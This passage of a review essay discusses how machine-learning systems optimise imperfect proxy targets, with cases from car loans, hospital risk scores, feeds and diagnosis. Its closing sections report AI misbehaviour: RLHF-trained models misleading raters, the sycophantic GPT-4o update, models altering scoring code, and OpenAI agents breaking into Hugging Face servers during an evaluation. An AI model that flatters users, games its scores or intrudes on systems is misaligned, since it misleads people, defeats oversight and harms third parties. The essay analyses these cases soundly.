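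To test whether a proxy is incomplete in a way that matters, we need evidence on whether something it omits gets worse as the proxy improves. A trial can provide this if it measures both and runs past the early stage, when they may rise together. Results from stored data are weaker evidence, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress, because a fixed dataset cannot show how users, publishers and borrowers respond to the system.

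Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. In the example above, the reflective self wants 10 items. If the user looks at 19, the excess of 9 is evidence of moreishness, which visit length alone does not show. Platforms could also check whether people rate longer visits more highly. If ratings rise with length at first and then fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. Minimising the excess would be a poor objective on its own, though, because the excess is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

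## Explanations for why the wrong target is chosen

The formal models describe what happens when a system optimises a given proxy, but not why a company chose that proxy. The best evidence on that choice comes from researchers who have watched or interviewed the people who build machine-learning systems.

### A car-loan model whose target kept changing

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at a large American e-commerce company. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so dealers would keep buying them.

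Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a good lead. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. That made each dealer's past financing decisions the natural target, but few dealers shared these with CarCorp, and they had little reason to.

The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. American law stopped CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without people's consent. The company had only approximate ranges, for about 10% of its leads, and its suppliers divided the ranges differently. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team trained models to predict whether a score was above 500. But many people were in a range that straddled 500, such as 476 to 525,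 and the models did little better than chance on them. Free tax data did not help, and the team couldn't tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

By then a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the chance of getting finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each step was sensible, but errors accumulate along the chain. If each measure correlated at 0.8 with the next, and the errors at each step were unrelated, the credit score would correlate at only 0.8³, or about 0.51, with the quality of the lead.

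The choice of target also affected who might get a loan. Predicting each dealer's decisions gives most people a chance of reaching some dealer, but it repeats any prejudice in those decisions. A cut-off at 500 excludes everyone below it, including people whom dealers used to finance, though it may lead dealers to consider others they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not regard either target as clearly fairer. The staff never explicitly debated the question, and the available data and the price of buying more influenced the target far more than anyone's ethical views. None of the targets measured whether a loan would help the borrower.

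This is a single project that never produced a working model, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. Poor accuracy stopped it. If the team had been able to predict scores above 500, it would have had little reason to question whether the score was a good stand-in.

### Strict about accuracy, flexible about validity

Guerdan and colleagues found similar compromises when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, in late 2023. The interviewees wanted a target to reflect the goal, which researchers call validity, but also to be predictable, simple, cheap and usable elsewhere. They tended to compromise on validity, while several had fixed thresholds for accuracy. One used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists are stricter about accuracy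 because it can be expressed as one number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first chose a heart condition as the target. It was hard to predict, so they switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new target, so the model may not have been predicting much. The interviewee only wanted to demonstrate a method, and said they would have worried more about a model for patients.

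Colleagues can also reject a better target. Another interviewee combined several outcomes into a measure of students' engagement. Software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the interviewee used a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data".

Teams save time by copying a target or measure that others have used, a practice Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking. For example, the developer of an essay-marking tool adopted the most prominent measure in the field. The model that scored best on it almost never gave the top mark of six, and some students submitted 30 or more attempts trying to get a six. The developer then changed the measure.

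One healthcare team abandoned a model of coeliac disease rather than accept a weak target. The model was accurate, but a data scientist on the team realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone. The team could not find a way round this problem, which is known as selective labels.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and people may remember their past projects selectively. The interviews therefore cannot show how common each compromise is, but they are some evidence that data scientists do sometimes think about validity.

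### The goal is not on record

One explanation is that nobody has recorded the outcome the system is meant to optimise. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many systems depend on qualities that developers can only infer, such as a patient's need for care or a teacher's effectiveness. Any measure of these qualities rests on assumptions, and harm follows when developers mistake the measure for the quality itself. Hospitals that used the cost-based risk score, for example, assumed that the patients with the highest costs had the greatest needs and would benefit most from extra care.

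Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that bias from choosing the wrong target is harder to detect than other kinds. According to Passi and Barocas, this is because test data are usually labelled in the same way as training data, so a biased label does not show up as an error.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measure against a related one that is not part of it, such as checking a cost-based score against blood test results. The comparison has to be independent, because a score that predicts reoffending from arrests will agree with other scores based on arrests, and all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Mhasawade and colleagues show that such a check can be informative even when the goal can't be measured. If the second measure depends on the goal in the same way for every group, a disparity on that measure implies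 a disparity on the goal. Finding no disparity is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can hide one.

Missing data can explain a poor target only until the data become available, and some developers had the data all along. The hospital whose patients Obermeyer and colleagues studied held diagnoses and test results alongside its cost records. The need for some proxy does not explain why a developer picks a worse one than the records allow.

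### The target suits the firm

A firm may also choose a target because it is profitable. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the designer's private objective from the social welfare that a policymaker cares about. On this view, a lender that predicts default and ignores borrowers' welfare has made no error by its own objective. CarCorp earned most of its revenue from dealers, and it defined a good lead as one that a dealer could finance. If this explanation is right, better data alone will not change the target, but a new law or a different source of revenue might.

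Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, reply that profit can't be the only cause, because non-profit organisations and governments also use algorithms that serve people badly. This point is fair but not decisive, since non-profits also have budgets to protect. Firms that pick a target against their own interests are harder to explain by profit, such as the British lender that rewarded its examiners for avoiding early default and lost profitable customers. If we assume that the target must have profited the lender in some hidden way, the profit explanation could fit any choice.

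### People's actions misreport their aims

Morewedge and colleagues attribute the choice of the wrong target to the assumption that behaviour reveals people's normative preferences, meaning what they would rationally prefer. Most smokers, for instance, smoke despite wanting to quit. People also save more for retirement when the money comes from future pay rises than from their present income. An algorithm would infer that people like to save a lot or a little depending on which arrangement its training data came from.

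This explanation holds even when the firm does not profit from the wrong target. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what to stock by tracking what its owner eats. It is sold like any other appliance, so the maker gains nothing if the owner eats more. The pantry would still restock biscuits that the owner was trying to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues apply the same idea to professionals. An algorithm that automates a radiologist predicts diagnoses made in the moment, although the aim is to capture what they call reflective judgements.

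If the explanation is right, algorithms that learn from quick, automatic behaviour should be more biased than those that learn from deliberate choices. An audit of Facebook, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, found this pattern. The News Feed was biased against posts by friends from another group, but the audit detected no bias in friend suggestions, which rely on less automatic behaviour. The result held for race, and for Hindus and Muslims in India. This is good evidence that the type of behaviour matters, although the two systems may also differ in other ways.

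Morewedge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22% less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being. Boston University's *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* adds that they spent more time with their families. These results suggest that some use was habitual, but they provide little evidence about ranking, because deactivation removes the whole site.

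A firm that stops trusting behaviour needs another way to judge what users want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink describe a dilemma for behavioural economics in which leaving people alone does little about their mistakes, but nudging them requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They hope that algorithms can instead help people work out what they would choose on full reflection. Surveys are only a partial answer because, as Morewedge and colleagues concede, people often cannot explain their own preferences. They recommend combining stated preferences with behaviour and observing users over longer periods. Misplaced trust in behaviour also does not explain why a company would keep a measure it knows is misleading.

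### Teams are judged on what moves quickly

The remaining explanation is that firms judge teams on short-run results, as Cunningham describes at social media companies. Guerdan and colleagues also report from interviews that a simple measure is easier to defend to co-workers than a more valid but complicated one. They saw teams gradually relax their standards of validity to gain accuracy or simplicity, and suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start.

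If this explanation is right, firms will sometimes choose targets that damage their own long-run interests, and longer tests will lead them to change course. The cases of misleading early results at YouTube and Facebook fit this prediction, but they are few. Managers also decide how long tests run and set teams' goals. If they keep rewarding short-run engagement after a long test has shown the harm, the organisation is doing what they want, and this explanation becomes hard to distinguish from one based on incentives.

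### What a better target would have cost

Mullainathan co-wrote papers that support three of these explanations, so they do not belong to rival schools. More than one can be true of the same system, but they differ on whether a better target was available and what an organisation would have had to spend or give up to adopt it.

| Explanation | Was a better target available? | Effect of adopting it on the firm |
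|---|---|---|
| Measurement | No, unless someone collected new data | The expense of collecting the data |
| Incentive | Yes | Lower profit, even in the long run |
| Human behaviour | Yes, by asking people or observing them for longer | Less recorded use, with an uncertain effect on profit |
| Organisation | Yes | Worse short-run results but higher profit later |

A two-week test cannot show whether a firm chooses the wrong target because of its incentives or its organisation, since the better target looks bad at first under either explanation. Suppose a new ranking lowers a feed's engagement by 2% in two weeks. If profit is lower after two years, the firm had a financial reason to reject the change, whereas higher profit would show that the short test was misleading.

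Facebook staff already had a better objective, which put less weight on downstream sharing, but Zuckerberg would not extend it beyond civic and health posts if it materially lowered "meaningful social interactions". Because the chief executive set that condition, a junior team's goals cannot be the whole explanation. Incentives are more plausible, but he was protecting a measure of interaction rather than profit. Without a long test, nobody can tell whether the change would have cost Facebook money or only lowered an internal figure. Users' behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they value, which helps to explain why comments were a poor measure, but not why Facebook kept relying on them after its researchers reported the side effects.

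The British high-cost lender already had long-run profit in its records and could have used it as the target. Dobbie and colleagues estimated that this would have earned the lender more, before the expense of building and running a model. The lender's choice of target therefore probably reduced its profit, which fits the organisational explanation, as does the high turnover among its examiners. A target based on borrowers' welfare, by contrast, would have required new data, which the lender had little financial reason to collect.

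The developers of the hospital cost score could have trained it to predict the index of health and cost, which removed most of the measured bias without new inputs. Missing data therefore explains why nobody predicted the benefit of the care programme, but not why the score predicted cost alone. Incentives may have played some part, since insurers want to know about future costs, but the maker's willingness to work on a replacement suggests that it did not expect a large loss. Piggybacking on the industry's usual target, cost, is at least as plausible an explanation, since a developer who did so could have done well in the Society of Actuaries' comparison of such models. This is an inference from the industry's habits, and only the developers' records could confirm it.

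## Whether the failures show a general limit of current methods

A more careful developer could have avoided the failure of the hospital cost score. Some critics make the stronger claim that such failures follow from how machine learning works and will recur whatever target developers choose.

### Three claims about imperfect targets

The argument for a general limit often combines three claims that need different evidence.

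| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Every measurable target is imperfect | Nobody can record the goal in full, and whatever people do record also depends on other things |
| Optimising an imperfect target must do serious harm | The target and the goal diverge among the options the system picks, nobody corrects this in time, and people end up much worse off than without the system |
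| No available method can learn a good enough target | Better labels, added constraints and people's own judgements all fall short of some stated standard |

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 places in a care programme and 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would benefit.

| How the hospital fills the places | Participants who benefit |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 20 |
| Staff's judgement | 35 |
| Model that predicts cost | 40 |
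| Model that predicts illness | 60 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100 |

Cost and illness are both imperfect targets, but choosing people with either model does more good than having the staff choose. Whether finding 60 people who benefit is good enough depends on a standard the hospital has to set. If the cost model had found only 10, using it would have been worse than a lottery.

Every target is almost certainly imperfect when the goal is as broad as health or welfare, but this implies little because the imperfection may be small. The claim is less certain for narrow goals. For example, a lender that wants only its money back can record almost exactly how much was repaid.

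Optimising an imperfect target does not always do serious harm. When Netflix improved its engagement-based recommender, subscribers finished more titles and rated more of them positively. Theorems about proxies give conditions for harm but do not show that real systems meet them. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, under broad assumptions, almost any imperfect proxy allows some change in behaviour that improves results on the proxy but worsens them on the goal. Training may never produce that change, and the harm may be slight if it does.

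The claim that no method can learn a good enough target is the hardest to establish, because a single success in a field would refute it for that field.

### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case that the problem is general. It defines "predictive optimization" as the use of machine learning to predict someone's future and make decisions about that person accordingly. Loan models and the hospital cost score fit this definition, but a model trained on radiologists' findings does not, because it copies past judgements. Feeds are a borderline case. The definition covers a travel agency that advertises to people it expects to go on holiday soon, but the paper does not examine any feed.

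The researchers went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible applications and chose eight with serious consequences. One is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again or miss a hearing. The others include Upstart's loan model, the hospital cost score, Facebook's suicide prediction and a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* reports that the researchers also read more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven criticisms from them.

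| Shortcoming | An example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so advice from the college will not help |
| The target differs from the goal | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training data differ from the cases in use | Some places use a pre-trial risk tool although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
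| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS has 137 inputs but is about as accurate as a formula with two |
| Errors differ between groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally well calibrated for both cannot also give both the same rate of false alarms |
| People cannot effectively challenge decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
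| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys gave patients a reason to neglect their own |

Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the seven shortcomings undermine all three justifications and arise from steps that every such project shares. Developers could, for example, run trials to learn which decisions help, but they might wait years for results and would lose the main attraction of the approach, which is that it needs only existing data. Wang and colleagues therefore want people to presume that a new system is illegitimate until its developer has answered their objections, and provide 27 questions for the purpose.

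Wang and colleagues report some evidence of every shortcoming in every system, 56 combinations in all. In the 2023 draft, the evidence is concrete for 22 of these and "partial or circumstantial" for 34. For Upstart, only the evidence on the limits of prediction is concrete. The researchers reply that partial evidence is not necessarily weak and often reflects companies' secrecy. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more information, but it does not show that a particular system has a particular fault. The researchers also drew on past controversies and chose systems with enough documentation to criticise, so their results cannot show how common serious failures are.

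Several of the shortcomings do not depend on the target, since a system with a perfect target could still be impossible to challenge or make more errors for one group. Epic's sepsis model also counts against the general claim. Wang and colleagues cite the first version as a failure caused by the limits of prediction, but the second version, built on a clinical definition of sepsis, was far more accurate, so better design removed much of what had looked like a limit. Their argument is mainly about social outcomes, though, such as crime, which they consider harder to predict than biological ones.

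Their strongest point is that predicting an outcome differs from knowing what to do about it. Kleinberg and other economists had argued that many policy decisions need only a good forecast, just as deciding whether to take an umbrella does. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within months. They estimated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

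Wang and colleagues object that almost 80% of these refusals would rest on a wrong prediction. Their objection leaves out the lower-risk patients who would get the operations instead. But the economists assumed that patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally, and patients differ in how much pain they have and how well they recover. The economists' calculation therefore cannot show whether giving the operations to lower-risk patients would do more good overall.

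Wang and colleagues accept that some systems open to their criticisms are legitimate, and they do not claim that every imperfect target does serious harm. They demand more justification when the consequences are severe, the person has little choice or the decision imposes a burden. The journal version (2024) rewords the thesis to say that the concerns it raises cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

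### Metrics without machine learning

Thomas (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, a post that she and David Uminsky later expanded into a paper. She argues that most current AI optimises metrics, which are proxies that people game and that favour short-term results. In her view, AI makes these problems more likely because it optimises so efficiently.

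Some of her best examples involve no machine learning. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Under intense pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. In several American states, teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores after the authorities began using the scores to judge teachers. These cases are good evidence that pressure on a measure can corrupt it. They also suggest that the problem lies partly in how organisations use measures, so it would remain if a person set the targets instead of a model.

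Thomas would keep metrics, but she recommends using several without merging them into one score, listening to people's accounts of their experience, and involving those the system will affect. This advice would make little sense if optimising an imperfect measure always did serious harm.

### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

A model can also fail when its target is right. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied "underspecified" training procedures, meaning those that can produce many models that do equally well in the usual test.

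Suppose a model predicts kidney injury from two inputs. A reflects the state of the kidneys, B reflects when staff order blood tests, and the two always have the same value in the training data. The model's prediction is

$$f = wA + (1-w)B$$

Every value of w gives the same predictions on those data, and on new cases from the same hospital. The usual test therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses only the kidneys (w = 1) from one that uses only the staff's routine (w = 0). Which one the developers get may depend on the random numbers used to start training. At a hospital with different routines, A might be 1 and B might be 0, and the prediction would then be w, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

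D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so the copies had learned different things despite scoring almost the same on ordinary photographs.

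They found the same pattern in medicine. Ten models for diabetic eye disease differed from each other more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference. Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence of the pattern. Accuracy varied between models for some skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation.

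D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients at American veterans' hospitals. On the standard test, all 15 scored within about two points of one another. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing the injury, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two models that differed only in their random starting point changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

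These results are strong evidence against relying on the standard test. They are much weaker evidence that no good model can be learned, because one of the models that tied on that test may be the right one. Developers can look for it by adding requirements. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test. A shortcut that improves test accuracy is harder to give up, because removing it lowers the model's score.

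But developers have to know which requirements to add. In the language models that D'Amour and colleagues tested, doing well on one special test was usually a poor guide to doing well on another. A hospital that has tested a model with a new camera may still know little about how well the model works on different skin types. The experiments date from 2020, so they do not measure how much the newest models vary.

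### Repairs and the alternatives to a model

Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the hospital cost study, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Retraining the cost score on a different target removed most of its measured bias, which supports his argument. Persuading thousands of doctors to change how they judge patients would probably be harder.

Wang and colleagues reply that such a repair treats a symptom. A better score does not give patients easier access to clinics or more reason to trust doctors, or show which treatment would help them. This criticism is fair, but a patient who gets a place in the programme because of a better score still gains something, even if the causes of the inequality remain.

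Wang and colleagues also suggest repairs, such as studying the effects of decisions and using simpler models, and they note that each one moves a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimisation. This risks making the general claim true by definition, since a system that solved the problems might no longer count as an example of predictive optimisation. A hospital choosing a tool has little reason to care whether the repaired version still fits the definition.

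Defenders of these systems also point out that people make mistakes and rely on proxies. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Written rules have faults too, because officials often choose crude categories and never test whether they work. The British loan examiners, for example, focused on avoiding early default, a poor target that they pursued at the expense of both profit and fairness.

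Models do not always do better than people. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In another study, a child maltreatment tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than those made before the tool was introduced. These examples and the British loan study do not show whether, in general, a model with an imperfect target is worse than the people it replaces.

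Institutions have options besides a model and an official's intuition. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among qualified applicants when nobody can predict success well, though not for decisions such as bail. They also praise the priority groups that American authorities used for scarce COVID-19 vaccines. People could understand and debate these groups, which put health workers near the front partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. But age determined much of the order because it predicts the risk of death, so the authorities were also using a proxy, although one with the advantage that everyone could see it.

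Critics can reply that even where proxy and goal have moved together, as at Netflix, this must be shown for each system and may stop being true. Coston and Kawakami (2022) take a position between the two sides in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They propose questions to help developers and officials discuss whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Their approach accepts that a proxy can be good but does not assume that a developer has found a good one.

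### Learning the objective from people's judgements

If choosing a target by hand is so difficult, developers could try to learn it from people. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT already do this. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, often fitted so that

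$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score highly.

This method can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact. But the score predicts what raters prefer, which is another proxy, and their ratings can't train the reward model to penalise errors they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that such training can make answers more convincing to the people judging them even when the answers are wrong.

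### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Feedback from ordinary users can go wrong, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

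OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update discussed in the paper added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

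A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

$$8 + 5w \quad \text{(honest)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6 + 9w \quad \text{(flattering)}$$

The honest answer wins if w is below 0.5 and loses to the flattering one if w is above 0.5. The ratings could be sound for most other questions and still change which answer wins here.

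OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this decision "the wrong call". In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube and Facebook had run into the same difficulty with short tests of their feeds.

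The account is credible because it is an admission against the company's interest, but OpenAI published neither the weights nor a measure of how much flattery increased. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes may have contributed, including some involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Without a comparison that removed only the thumbs-up signal, outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

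The case is also poor evidence that learning from judgements cannot work. OpenAI had trained the earlier, more balanced version with human feedback too. Its testers noticed a problem before release, but OpenAI gave their judgements less weight than the ratings and test results that favoured the update. After release, users' reactions helped the company recognise the problem within days.

### Whether more capable models still exploit their scores

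The evidence so far does not suggest that more capable language models will understand what their developers meant and stop exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models given programming tasks sometimes altered the code that scored them, or copied an existing solution instead of solving the problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get information that would help them score well. Greater ability had given them more ways to pursue a score, including some that their developers had not authorised.

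The incident is good evidence that the problem persists in very capable models, but it does not show how common the problem is or whether it is becoming more frequent. An evaluation score also differs from a training reward, although an agent trained to earn rewards may learn to seek high scores elsewhere. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

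### Feeds, loans and diagnosis

The GPT-4o case applies most directly to feeds. A thumbs-up and a like are both quick reactions that can reward something pleasant over something useful. Asking users for more considered answers does not fully remove the problem. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, which ranked posts by users' answers, still contained many attacks on the other side. A tool that lets users set the weight of each value does not need to infer the weights from their reactions, but users may still choose weights that flatter them.

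A feed also differs from a chatbot because it selects from posts that people have already written, whereas a chatbot can compose whatever answer scores best. Much of the adaptation in a feed comes from publishers and political parties, who learn what the ranking rewards. Evidence about language models cannot show how quickly these groups will adapt or how much harm will follow.

Most of the loan models in the documented cases have no comparable way to exploit a score. Developers fit them to old repayment records, which the models cannot change to make their predictions look better. The comparison would be closer if a lender let a system learn by trial and error which terms and collection times bring in the most money. Such a system might learn to collect repayments just after the deadline, when a late fee applies, as already happened to some borrowers in Malawi.

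Learning the objective from borrowers would raise a different problem, because someone who has just received a loan may rate it highly before having to repay it. A lender could ask again after several months, but some borrowers would still owe money, as they did in the Nigerian trial. The lender would also have to ask people it had refused, who have no loan to rate.

In diagnosis, learning from people is partly the source of the problem, because doctors' judgements already supply many of the labels. If a hospital trained a sepsis model on which alerts doctors found helpful, doctors might approve alerts that confirmed their suspicions and dismiss the early ones that mattered most. The new model could then repeat the fault of Epic's first version. Collecting the ratings after each patient's outcome was known would help, but the hospital would still have no ratings for patients whose sepsis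 the model and the doctors had both missed.
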